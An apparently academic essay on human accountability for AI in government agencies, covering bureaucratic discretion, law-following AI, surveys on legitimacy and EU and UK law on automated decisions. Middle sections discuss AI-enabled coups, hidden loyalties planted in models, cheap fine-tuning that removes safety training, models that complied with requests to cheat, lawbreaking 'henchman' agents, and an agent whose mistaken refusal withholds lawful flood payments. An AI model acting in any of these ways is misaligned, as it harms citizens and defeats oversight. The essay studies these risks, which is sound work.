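In 1940 Carl Friedrich, a political scientist at Harvard, argued that modern government had become too technical for parliaments and courts to supervise closely. He thought the public had to rely on officials' sense of professional responsibility, which their colleagues would help to maintain. The British political scientist Herman Finer replied in *Administrative Responsibility in Democratic Government* (1941) that elected representatives should direct officials as closely as technically possible and be able to punish them. He feared that officials who answered mainly to their consciences would end up deciding what the public ought to want.

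Jackson (2009), in *Responsibility versus accountability in the Friedrich-Finer debate*, describes accountability as obeying orders and responsibility as acting on a judgement of the greater good. In Bovens's sense, though, an official who disobeys can still be accountable if she has to defend her refusal before a court or parliamentary committee.

Friedrich had been wrong to trust officials before. Turner (2023) recounts in *Carl Friedrich's Path to "Totalitarianism"* that he defended the German president's use of emergency powers in the early 1930s and predicted that Germany would stay a constitutional democracy, with its professional civil service as the backbone. In 1937 he admitted that the Nazis "make me look like a fool", although he still expected to be right in the long run.

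His prediction had some basis. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared a nationalist politician, Wolfgang Kapp, chancellor. Senior civil servants refused to work for him, the central bank would not release money, and a general strike shut down the city. Kapp gave up within days. But most of the generals consulted had also refused the elected government's request to stop the rebels, and ministers had to flee the capital. In 1933 most civil servants stayed in their jobs and worked for Hitler, whose government soon passed a law to dismiss Jewish officials and political opponents.

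Officials who act on conscience can also deny people their legal rights. Kim Davis, an elected county clerk in Kentucky, cited her religious beliefs when she stopped issuing marriage licences in 2015, after the US Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples could marry. She spent five days in jail for contempt of court. Couples got their licences because her deputies were willing to issue them. A whole department of officials who objected to an elected government's programme could block it for years, and voters would have no way to remove them.

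In *Resisting illiberalism*, Bauer (2026) worries more about officials who obey than about those who refuse. In Max Weber's model, officials may warn a minister about a decision but must carry it out if the minister insists. Bauer argues that this neutrality can make them complicit when an elected government sets out to dismantle democracy. He points to research that would justify resistance once a government expands its power by undermining rights, courts or other constitutional limits.

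Such a threshold is risky because officials have to judge for themselves whether the government has crossed it. Davis, for example, believed that a court had overstepped its authority. It is safer to ask officials to refuse only clearly illegal orders, and to refuse them openly so that a court can rule on the dispute. Officials could then refuse the minister's order about the petition, but not a lawful cut in benefits, even a harsh one that they strongly disliked.

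### Why a mixed office may work better

Staff who see their work in different ways may be useful to one another even if they never receive an unlawful order. For *When the State Meets the Street* (2017), the political theorist Bernardo Zacka spent eight months as a receptionist at an anti-poverty agency in the north-eastern United States. On his first day, the agency had just stopped seeing people without appointments, and clients were starting to apply for that season's help with heating costs. A man with two screaming children swore at him. Zacka felt sorry for the man, then wanted to put him in his place, and finally told him blankly that he was just doing his job. That afternoon, a case manager whose client had not turned up told Zacka he could send her anyone he thought needed to be seen.

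He links these three impulses to lasting attitudes that officials adopt to cope with pressure. Caregivers concentrate on the client in front of them, enforcers look for people who break the rules, and indifferent officials process files and keep their distance. Each attitude reduces the job to one of its demands. Even honest, skilled and committed officials can adopt one of them, which makes the problem harder to notice than corruption.

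Zacka's remedy is partly to have officials work alongside people with different outlooks. If an enforcer demands a third document from a claimant, a colleague may ask why two were not enough. If a caregiver spends the whole morning on one family, someone will point out that others are waiting. Managers have to sustain this disagreement, because offices tend to drift towards a single view of clients.

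Zacka bases this argument on fieldwork, which did not measure whether mixed offices decide better than uniform ones. A mix also has the drawback that an applicant's future can depend on which official she gets, as it did with the asylum judges in Miami, who had very different attitudes. Zacka's argument is strongest for offices whose members discuss their cases and correct one another, and it gives little support to a system in which each official decides alone.

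Vredenburgh (2023), in *AI and bureaucratic discretion*, applies Zacka's account to software. She thinks an AI system in a public agency often resembles a front-line official more than a neutral instrument, and usually the indifferent type of official. If an agency uses the system everywhere, its treatment of people may become too uniform. In the housing-benefit case, there would be no colleague to question whether a woman with a perfect record had suddenly hidden a month's wages.

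Language models weaken the first part of this argument, since an agency can instruct one to be as warm or as suspicious as it likes. It could bring back some of the disagreement by running two, one looking for reasons to pay a claimant and the other for reasons to refuse. But a manager who found the generous model inconvenient could delete its instructions in a minute, whereas removing a stubborn caseworker takes a disciplinary process and perhaps a tribunal. Schmitz and Bryson reject the picture of identical machines replacing individual people. They worry instead that an agency with fewer and less independent staff will be less able to resist extreme policies.

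### Taking power without helpers

"AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, develops that worry. Anyone who wants to seize a state has always needed soldiers, police and officials to cooperate. The paper describes three ways AI could remove this need. A head of government could replace these people with systems built to obey the leadership. Someone who helps build the systems could give them a hidden loyalty that shows only when it matters. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan a takeover, break into military computers or produce weapons.

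Reluctance among soldiers and police recently helped protect democracy in South Korea. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Citizens blocked their way, many soldiers moved slowly, and within three hours 190 members got inside and voted to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it credited the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police carrying out their orders half-heartedly. Few of those soldiers openly refused orders. Machines that carried out orders promptly might have emptied the building before the vote.

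People have also obeyed far worse orders when they could have declined. In July 1942 the commander of a German reserve police battalion told about 500 men that they had to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of Józefów, a town in occupied Poland. He offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it, and about a dozen stepped forward. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning estimated that at least 80 per cent of the men assigned to the shooting kept shooting until the battalion had killed about 1,500 people. The men who stepped out were not punished, so fear of punishment cannot explain why the rest stayed, and conformity probably mattered more.

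The battalion could do without a few dozen men, but in Seoul a delay of a few hours was enough, and a single person may be enough to stop a plan that depends on secrecy. Suppose a secret and illegal scheme needs the help of 100 officials, each with a 5 per cent chance of exposing it. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them will expose it is 99.4 per cent. Real officials are less independent than this because they watch one another, as the men at Józefów did. If one AI model fills all 100 posts, with the same 5 per cent chance of exposing the scheme, the scheme will probably stay secret, because the copies will tend to behave alike, just as they make the same mistakes. But a model that refused 99 times in 100 would be a better safeguard than any group of frightened people.

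Much therefore depends on how companies build their models. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that illegitimate seizures of power have needed the cooperation of many people. It tells Claude to refuse to help with one, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. It also says that it does not fully apply to some of the company's specialised models. OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, rules out using the company's models to erode participation in civic processes.

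These commitments are welcome, but a company can rewrite them without asking anyone. They also let the company interpret words such as "illegitimate", which gives it a lot of influence over a government that runs on its software.

### Building agents that refuse

One alternative is to take the limits from public law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) proposes that AI agents in government should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. The agents would have to obey a broad set of legal duties, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law, and governments could not use an agent in certain posts until someone had shown that it reliably obeyed them. Programmers would not need to translate every statute into code, because language models can already read the law, look up changes to it and reason about how it applies.

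O'Keefe and colleagues contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which would break the law whenever that served their principal. A henchman might still obey most laws, but only to keep its principal out of trouble. If the minister told it to stop the petitioners' benefits, it would estimate the chance of discovery and the resulting harm to the minister, and go ahead if the risk looked small. Human officials sometimes think like this too, but the risk of going to prison or being sued can also deter them, and it wouldn't deter an agent.

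They doubt that governments should refuse to use agents. Citizens would miss out on better services, and other countries might use them anyway. Governments may also need trusted AI to monitor private systems that people can no longer check on their own.

An AI agent has nothing to lose by refusing an order, because it has no pension or family for a minister to threaten and does not feel ashamed to be the only one who objects. But Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) found little sign of this advantage in the language models they tested. They had people or models report dice rolls on behalf of someone who earned more for higher numbers. When that person plainly asked them to cheat, the people often refused, while the models usually complied. Explicitly forbidding the models to cheat in that task reduced cheating more than general appeals to honesty did. Those models are now old, and developers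 can train models to refuse, so the result mainly shows that refusal does not come automatically.

Others can remove the behavior that developers train into an AI model. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. A government that holds its own copy of a model can retrain it the same way without outsiders knowing. A minister who wants 100 officials to break the law has to persuade or replace them one at a time, and each conversation creates another witness. With software, the minister needs only the engineer who can change it. An AI agent trained to follow the law therefore protects against a minister only if the minister cannot order that change alone. A second body, such as an auditor who reports to parliament, would have to approve it.

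The minister's staff could get an agent to comply without retraining it by falsely telling it that the petitioners had all failed an identity check. A human official might recognize some of the names or hear gossip about the real reason, but the agent might see only the records someone chose to give it.

### Who answers for a refusal?

O'Keefe and colleagues give an example of how an AI official could leave a victim without redress. A prison warden forges a doctor's note to withhold a prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. In the United States, the prisoner could sue the warden, and the state would probably pay the damages. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner could not sue it, because it is not a "person" under the relevant statute. The pharmacist who trusted the note would not be liable, and the state might be immune. A legislature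 could provide a remedy by waiving the state's immunity or making a named official liable, whether or not the agent was law-following.

They would place legal duties directly on AI agents without making them legal persons. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, compares this with Spain's entities without legal personality, such as an estate that the heirs have not yet accepted, which can owe tax. The comparison shows that the law can place duties on something that is not a person. But an estate has property from which to pay and heirs who will want the matter settled, and an AI agent has neither. The proposal is still at an early stage. More than forty scholars discussed it at a workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) do not present a consensus.

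Mistaken refusals raise a harder problem. Suppose parliament approves emergency payments after a flood, but the agency's AI agent misreads the statute and refuses to send them. Families go without money for a week, and the agent can neither compensate them nor meaningfully apologise. If the company that built the agent has final authority over what the statute means, an unelected supplier can block an act of parliament. If the minister can overrule the agent, the payments can go out, but the minister can also overrule it when it refuses to punish the petitioners.

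German civil service law has a procedure that could separate the two cases. An official who doubts that an order is lawful must tell her superior, and then the next superior up. If the second superior also confirms the order, she must carry it out, but responsibility passes to those who confirmed it. She must still refuse if the act would plainly be a crime or would violate human dignity. An AI agent could follow the same procedure by stopping, stating which law it thought the order broke, and waiting for a named person to confirm the order in writing, with a copy to a court or auditor outside the minister's control. The flood payments would go out within hours, and someone would answer for the delay. If the order was to punish the petitioners, a court would at least have a signed confirmation to act on.

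None of this would help against a government that changes the law first. The German statute of April 1933 that removed Jewish civil servants was valid law, at least in form, because two weeks earlier parliament had given Hitler's cabinet the power to legislate. An AI agent that followed the statutes in force might have drafted the dismissal letters without objection. An official could see that the law was wrong even if it was formally valid, and could deliberately lose the file or warn the people on the list. That is a reason to keep enough people in the police, the army and the payment offices that a government needs their help to carry out an unjust law, although few German officials withheld theirs.

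## Do citizens accept AI decisions more readily when a person is visibly responsible?

A government needs the cooperation of its citizens as well as its officials. The psychologist Tom Tyler and others have found that people are more willing to obey the law when they think the authorities treat them fairly. If claimants accept a benefits agency's demands only when they believe a person made them, then whatever the philosophical arguments, the agency has a practical reason to keep people in charge, but also a reason to employ someone who only appears to be in charge.

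Most of the research concerns perceived legitimacy, not legitimacy itself.

### A say, a fair process and a good result

Many researchers divide perceived legitimacy into three parts, following the political scientists Fritz Scharpf and Vivien Schmidt. Input concerns who has a say in a decision, throughput concerns how the decision-makers reach it, and output concerns what it achieves.

Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, measured these ideas by asking participants to rate statements from 1 to 5. For input, the statements included "People like me could influence the decision-making process". For throughput, participants rated whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate. For output, they rated whether the process would achieve goals such as protecting the environment and, separately, whether they accepted the decision.

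In April 2019, 572 volunteers from a German online panel read about how the European Union divides its annual budget. For one group, politicians decided alone, as they do now. For another, an AI system decided alone. In a mixed arrangement, the system suggested a budget and politicians passed it.

Participants rated the AI system below the politicians on every measure, by about half a point on input (an effect size, r, of 0.25, where 0 means no difference) and a third of a point on process, or throughput (r = 0.15). They also rated the mixed arrangement about a quarter of a point below the politicians on input, but the two did not clearly differ on process or results.

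All three groups saw the same pie chart of spending, but participants thought the budget less likely to achieve its goals when a machine had chosen it (an average rating of 3.15, compared with 3.37). People's ratings of results therefore depend partly on who produced them, so "output" is a less independent measure than it sounds. The politicians also scored poorly on input, averaging only 1.90. The participants were volunteers and were better educated than the general public.

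Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis*, used similar measures with 1,205 people whose age, gender and education matched the German population. Possible sites for wind turbines were chosen either by a citizens' council or by an AI system using data that included how well local people accepted turbines. In both versions, a regional authority had to approve the sites.

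The version with AI scored 0.23 points lower on input. The estimated difference on process was 0.01 points, with a margin of error of about 0.1, so a large effect is unlikely. Reminding people that energy had become a matter of national security did not make them more favorable toward AI.

It is hard to say how much of the difference in input was due to AI. A citizens' council gives people a visible part in the decision, and such councils are not a routine part of German planning. Lünich and colleagues point out that the gap might have been smaller if they had compared the AI system with ordinary administration.

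They also cite a survey in which only about 15 per cent of Germans favoured using AI in political decisions. People may dislike the general idea but tolerate a particular system when a public authority must approve its proposals. However, participants in both experiments answered before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and many have since used AI.

### What people want from the person

Naomi Aoki ran an online experiment in Japan to test how assuring people that "humans are still in the decision loop" affects their trust in AI that draws up nursing-care plans. The paper's title, as listed in the University of Tokyo's *Faculty news*, suggests that the assurance mattered.

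*Algorithmic governance* (2025), a Finnish study, suggests that officials may care about human discretion even more than the public does. It describes survey experiments about automated decisions in child protection with 3,245 citizens and 842 senior public administrators. Both groups thought the decisions more legitimate when a person kept discretion and when the algorithm was transparent, but both effects were larger among the administrators. Administrators may know more about what can go wrong. They may also value discretion because exercising it is their job, in which case they could overestimate how much it reassures everyone else.

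In a Japanese survey about using AI to decide which patients need treatment first, members of the public were more willing than medical professionals to use the system's results directly, according to JST, Japan's science and technology agency. But nearly two and a half times as many members of the public as professionals thought that nobody should use it at all, a split that an average would hide.

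People can want a person involved and still care more about accuracy. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* describes research in which participants repeatedly chose between two imaginary medical visits. They were 18.4 per cent more likely to choose a visit if a clinician was present, but they cared more that the AI performed at least as well as a specialist. An instrumentalist would find those priorities sensible.

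A person's presence may also signal something other than responsibility, such as the chance to object. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, had 1,198 people in the United Kingdom read about decisions on tax, welfare and bail. Some descriptions covered how officials do the work now, and others how AI could do it and with what benefits. Reading about the benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but it also strengthened people's sense that they were losing control over important decisions, by 0.36 points from 4.14.

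Other participants read about the same benefits and one risk. The risk was that the state might become unable to manage without AI, that people might be unable to challenge AI decisions, or that nobody might be able to see how AI reached them. Whichever risk they read about, their sense of lost control rose to about 5.4 and their trust in government fell below the level for human officials. At least 65 per cent wanted the state to use less AI.

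Wuttke and colleagues call this pattern "failure by success" because an efficient system may win people over until they learn what they have given up. Their comparison is a little unfair to AI, since no group read about the failings of human officials. No group read about a safeguard against the risks either, so the experiment shows how much people dislike being unable to challenge a decision, but not whether a responsible official would restore their confidence.

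### When people prefer the machine

Several studies have found that people have no preference for human decision-makers, or that they think machines are fairer. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach review many of these studies in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (2022). In one with 600 participants, people thought a judge's bail decision was equally fair whether or not the judge had used a computer program. In another, students thought a university's admissions process was fairer and less biased when an algorithm ran it than when a committee did.

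Stakes alone cannot explain why studies disagree about whether people want a human to decide. High stakes made people want a human in studies of bail and divorce. But Theo Araujo and colleagues found in 2020 that people thought algorithms were fairer than human experts when the consequences were severe, such as a criminal charge, and about as fair otherwise.

People's views depend partly on the kind of task. In 2021, Rosanna Nagtegaal asked public employees about several decisions. They considered people fairer for complex tasks that are hard to quantify, and algorithms fairer for simple ones. By this reasoning, people might accept a machine's calculation of a claimant's debt but want a person to decide whether to waive it.

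People also judge a machine against the officials it would replace, so a visible official does little to reassure someone who expects that official to be prejudiced. Susan Miller and Lael Keiser (2021) asked Americans to compare a police officer with an automated red-light camera. Black participants preferred the camera when they had seen a picture suggesting that the police department employed few black officers.

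Human involvement seems to reassure citizens in Norway, where trust in government is high. Schmager, Grøder and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring citizens' stances on AI in public services*, showed 20 people a prototype of an AI-supported welfare service and interviewed them about it. Most were positive, and they mentioned that they trusted the government and that people would remain involved. Twenty interviews can't show how common these views are, but they help explain why a promise of human involvement might work better in one country than another.

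In a larger survey, *Automation scenarios* (Kaun, Larsson and Masso, 2025) asked 1,500 people in Estonia, 2,001 in Germany and 1,000 in Sweden about systems that sort jobseekers, assess risks to children and recognise faces for the police. Attitudes again differed between countries, depending on their type of welfare state, and varied with personal characteristics. The survey did not randomly vary whether a person was in charge, so it can't show what difference a responsible official makes.

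Finally, people like decisions that favour them. Ruotong Wang, Maxwell Harper and Haiyi Zhu (2020) told online workers that an algorithm had decided whether they would get a qualification that gives access to better work. Those who got it thought the algorithm fairer, and the outcome affected their views more than being told that the algorithm was heavily biased against some groups. Most of the other experiments left out this influence, because participants judged a procedure without having won or lost anything. A claimant who has just received a demand for 3,200 euros may think the process unfair whoever was in charge.

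### Whom people hold responsible

In *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 978 people in China to imagine that an AI system had calculated a welfare payment for them and that staff would confirm the amount. The researchers varied who had to answer for mistakes (the officials who operated the system, its developers or the system itself) and who would supervise them (political leaders, experts or citizens).

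Participants' trust, measured on a seven-point scale, was about 0.3 points higher when officials had to answer for decisions than when developers did, but only 0.1 points higher when a person had to answer than when the AI system did. Trust was also higher when citizens judged those answers, by 0.12 points over political leaders and 0.18 over experts. The differences are small, perhaps because nothing had gone wrong in the story. Wang and colleagues also suggest that people in China may see experts as too close to the government, so the low score for experts may not hold elsewhere.

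The preference for officials poses a problem for the view that responsibility should follow control. People may favour the official at the desk because her part in the decision is easy to see, but she often has the least control over the system. An agency that followed public opinion could create the "moral crumple zone" that Elish described.

When something goes wrong, an agency can't escape blame by pointing to its software. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,483 people in the Netherlands held public bodies no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by a person.

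But participants held the public body more responsible when it had developed the algorithm itself than when an outside company had. An agency that wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to buy its software, even though it would still choose the supplier and decide how to use the product. The claimant who lost her home was harmed just as much whether the agency or a contractor wrote the faulty code.

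Officials who disagree with an algorithm may worry that the public will blame them if they turn out to be wrong. Adam Ozer, Philip Waggoner and Ryan Kennedy's "The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers" (2024) tested this using survey experiments about judges with representative American samples. Participants did not generally blame a judge more for rejecting an algorithm's advice, or for following it. Advice from an algorithm also affected blame no more than advice from other sources. However, participants blamed a judge more for agreeing with an algorithm if they thought the judge was avoiding responsibility by doing so.

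Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge doctors whose treatment had harmed a patient. When an AI had recommended the standard treatment, participants judged doctors more favorably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. Rejecting advice to give an unusual treatment did not bring a similar benefit. A doctor who wanted to avoid blame would therefore have good reason to follow AI advice to give the standard treatment, even when she doubted it.

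There is no firm evidence that the public would punish the housing-benefit official for rejecting a flag, but her manager might. The staff at Polish job centres who almost never overruled the computer worried about how their supervisors would react, and a survey of citizens would not measure that pressure.

### A person who only sometimes checks

If people want someone involved, an agency could satisfy them with an official who has no time or power to change anything. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute calls this the "token human problem". Ben Green warns that human review can make a flawed system look acceptable, but this depends on people finding such a reviewer reassuring.

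Hermstrüwer and Langenbach came closest to testing this. They recruited 1,598 Americans online and described three decisions to them: whether police should search everyone in a small area for weapons, which pupils a school should admit, and where to settle refugees. Each participant read about one of four arrangements and rated its fairness from 1 to 7.

An official who consulted an algorithm and always fully analysed the case scored highest, at 5.20. An official working without an algorithm scored 4.89, and an algorithm that nobody could overrule scored 4.64. An official who formally had discretion but usually relied on the algorithm alone, analysing only some cases, scored 4.84, which was not significantly different from the score for an official working without an algorithm.

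On these figures, occasional checking by an official closed four fifths of the gap in perceived fairness between the machine and the unaided official, though the exact fraction is uncertain because the differences are small. With about 400 people in each group, the experiment could also easily have missed a 0.2-point difference between the occasional checker and the unaided official, so it doesn't prove that people think them equally fair.

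Participants did care whether the official worked on the case, since they rated the official who always checked 0.36 points above the one who sometimes did. But they knew the difference only because the researchers had described it to them. An agency can truthfully tell claimants that "an official makes every decision" under both arrangements. If its officials check only sometimes, many claimants will still imagine the careful official and give the agency credit for checks that nobody made.

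The experiment also suggests why people want a person involved. Participants expected the most accurate results from the official who always checked, which explained much of their preference for that arrangement. Expected accuracy did not explain why they disliked the algorithm deciding alone, because they thought it about as accurate as the unaided official. They seem to value a person's involvement partly for its own sake, and an agency can exploit this without improving its decisions.

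People who work with an algorithm can feel the same reassurance. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict American pupils' results in a maths test. They chose between recommendations from an algorithm and from another person, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. They chose the algorithm 66 per cent of the time when they had to submit the recommendation unchanged. This rose by 7 percentage points when they could adjust it, and their average confidence in their predictions rose from 41 to 48 out of 100.

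Being able to adjust the predictions made participants feel better about them, but this confidence was misplaced because the adjustments made the predictions less accurate. Participants were also least likely to correct the recommendations that were furthest from the truth. Because they were predicting test scores rather than receiving decisions about themselves, the finding applies more directly to officials than to claimants. Claimants could still be affected, because an official who feels in control may sincerely give them a wrong assurance.

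An agency can also reassure people with an explanation instead of a visible person. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* describes experiments with a mock version of a system that the Dutch police use. In the first experiment, with 717 people, any explanation of a recommendation increased trust and made people more likely to follow it. The added trust is good only if the explanation is accurate, which a claimant cannot easily check.

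### Can public approval make a decision rightful?

An agency could improve its ratings by adding an official's name to its letters demanding payment, but this would give it no more right to collect the money. High approval from a survey panel does not authorise a system either, because the participants represent nobody, cannot withdraw the system if they regret it, and do not answer to the people whose benefits it cuts. A parliament might reasonably consult such surveys when deciding what to authorise, just as it consults surveys about taxes.

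Low ratings also cannot show that a government acts wrongly when it lets a machine decide. Participants in the EU experiment rated the same budget lower when a machine had chosen it. Defenders of human responsibility may see this as a sign that people care about more than results. Instrumentalists can reply that participants also thought the machine's budget less likely to achieve its goals, with no evidence that it was, and that a widespread preference can be mistaken. Both positions are reasonable, and more surveys of the same kind would not show which is right.

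Publicity depends more directly on what people believe. If claimants believe that an official studied their files when she only clicked to confirm a flag, they cannot see how the agency is using its power, even if they are satisfied. To assess publicity, researchers would need to measure whether people's beliefs are correct as well as how favourable they are. Most of the experiments could not do this, because the researchers invented the procedures and told participants how they worked.

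An agency could test this by varying its letters to claimants. It could tell one randomly chosen group that an official had reviewed their files, and tell another that the official had two minutes for each file and did not contact any employers. If far fewer people in the second group accepted the decision, the agency would know that the first group's acceptance had depended on a false picture of what the official did.

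## What do laws now require of the responsible human?

Some current laws on automated decisions would allow an official to spend only two minutes on each file. Several apply only when a system decides alone, so an agency may be able to avoid them by having a person confirm each result. Newer laws also cover decisions that software only assists, but the most detailed of them, the European Union's AI Act, does not yet impose its main duties on benefits agencies.

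### When may a system decide alone?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, made with the person's explicit consent, or authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards. A benefits agency would normally need the third exception, so lawmakers must first have authorised the automation. This supports the argument's premise about authorisation. But Article 22 guarantees human intervention only under the contract and consent exceptions. Under the third, it leaves the choice of safeguards to the law that authorises the decisions.

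An agency can most easily avoid the ban through the word "solely", by pointing to an official who clicked to confirm a flag. In guidelines finished in 2018, European data protection authorities advised that a token reviewer does not count. A reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, they said, and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam took a similar view of Uber, which had closed drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their part in the decisions was little more than symbolic.

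The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case where a bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not have got an explanation from anyone, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score and SCHUFA had not refused the loan.

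The judges in the SCHUFA case did not specify how much reliance is too much. The staff at Polish job centres, who almost never changed the computer's result, would presumably exceed any sensible limit. The case concerned private contracts, but its reasoning also fits an official who confirms nearly every flag. That reasoning would have helped the Dutch families in the childcare benefits scandal less, because the reviewers could not rely on model scores they never saw. A lawyer would have had to argue that selection for review, which delayed payment on new applications, was itself a significant decision.

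German law adds a limit based on discretion. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act allows full automation only where a legal provision permits it and officials have neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. This serves the premise about authorisation, because the legislature has to approve the automation and officials keep the choices it left to them.

German housing benefit, however, falls under the Social Code, which has a looser test. An agency may fully automate a decision if there is no reason for an official to handle the case individually. It must also consider important facts that the person has provided but the automated process would miss. If the claimant in the housing-benefit case had written that her employer paid two months' wages together, the agency could not lawfully have ignored her letter just because its software had no field for that information. Both rules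 govern fully automated decisions, so they barely address an official who confirms a flag without thinking.

In June 2018, France's Constitutional Council approved a bill that let public bodies make individual decisions by algorithm alone. The bill required them to disclose their use of an algorithm to the people affected and to explain its main features on request. It also barred the use of sensitive data and entitled anyone who appealed to the agency to a new decision that did not rest on the algorithm alone. The Council added that officials must control the algorithm well enough to explain to the person, in detail, how it was applied in their case. It concluded that an agency may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval.

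That ruling does not ban all machine learning. A model that an agency trains, tests and then freezes does not revise its own rules, although a large neural network might still fail the requirement for a detailed explanation. The ruling serves the premise about reasons, and it treats officials' control over the algorithm as a condition for giving reasons. Like Article 22, it applies only when the algorithm is the sole basis for the decision.

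Britain loosened its rules on automated decisions when the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they inform the people affected, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox calls this a shift from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data, such as health records, so a benefits agency would find it harder to automate a decision that relied on a claimant's disability.

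A British agency still needs statutory power over benefits. But data protection law now requires less of it before it automates decisions and relies more on claimants to object afterwards, so protection depends less on prior authorisation and more on answering for results. The new law sets no deadline for a person to intervene, so deductions could start before anyone has looked at an objection, although ministers can add rules on timing.

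The British wording deals with nominal reviewers better than the EU's does. A decision counts as fully automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The Act does not otherwise define "meaningful". A minister can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations declaring that a particular arrangement does or does not count as meaningful involvement, so the status of two-minute reviews could change from one minister to the next.

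The police may withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, and their involvement must be meaningful. The intelligence services face a much lower standard. Their decisions are exempt from the restrictions on automation if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". Nobody has to use that opportunity, so the wording allows the human's role to be purely nominal.

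The European Commission also tried to rewrite Article 22. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, its proposal would have replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of circumstances that permit them. National governments resisted, and the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an April note on a compromise text, kept the prohibition with limited exceptions. A later draft, the Council's *Third Compromise text May 27 2026*, would let an organisation automate a decision that a contract requires even if a person could have made it, which matters more to banks than to benefits agencies. The governments agreed on their position on 21 October, as the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. Parliament had yet to settle its own, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The existing Article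 22 applies until Parliament and the Council agree on a change.

### What must the reviewer be able to do?

The EU's AI Act regulates the reviewer's powers in more detail. It classes a system as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. This covers the system in the housing-benefit case. Article 14 requires the company that builds a high-risk system to design it so that people can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the agency that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and support them.

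These duties come close to the argument's premise about control. An agency that forbade its official to reject a flag would clearly break them. It is less clear whether an agency that gave her two minutes would break them, because neither article sets a minimum time. Her lawyer could argue that an official without time to telephone an employer lacks the necessary support.

Under Article 14, reviewers should also remain aware of automation bias, although research on complacency suggests that awareness does little to prevent it. The article does not require agencies to test reviewers by inserting known errors into their queue. The Act sets a number of reviewers only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but lawmakers can exempt police, border and asylum authorities from this rule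 if they consider it disproportionate.

None of these duties binds the agency yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, policing and migration, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reasons were that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise compliance.

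The duties will generally not cover a system already in use when they take effect unless someone significantly changes its design. The original Act made an exception for systems intended for public authorities, which had to comply by August 2030 whether or not their designs changed. An agency that wants to delay these duties therefore has a reason to buy its software early and avoid significant design changes.

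The same amendment weakened a duty that already applied. Agencies used to have to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. Now they have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level. More usefully, under the amendment, organisations that use AI may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. An agency could use this permission to look for discrimination that its reviewers miss.

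The AI Act also has an exception that could leave a human reviewer with only nominal control. A system on the high-risk list can avoid being classed as high-risk if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not profile people. A supplier might claim this exception for a language model that summarises claimants' files. But an official who relies on a summary that omits a payslip has little real control over the result.

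The Act does less to make people answer for results. The agency's appointed reviewer does not have to explain herself to any outside body. Each member state decides to what extent authorities can fine its public bodies, and any fine would come out of public money. The market supervisor can investigate the system, but the claimant would still need a tribunal to cancel her debt.

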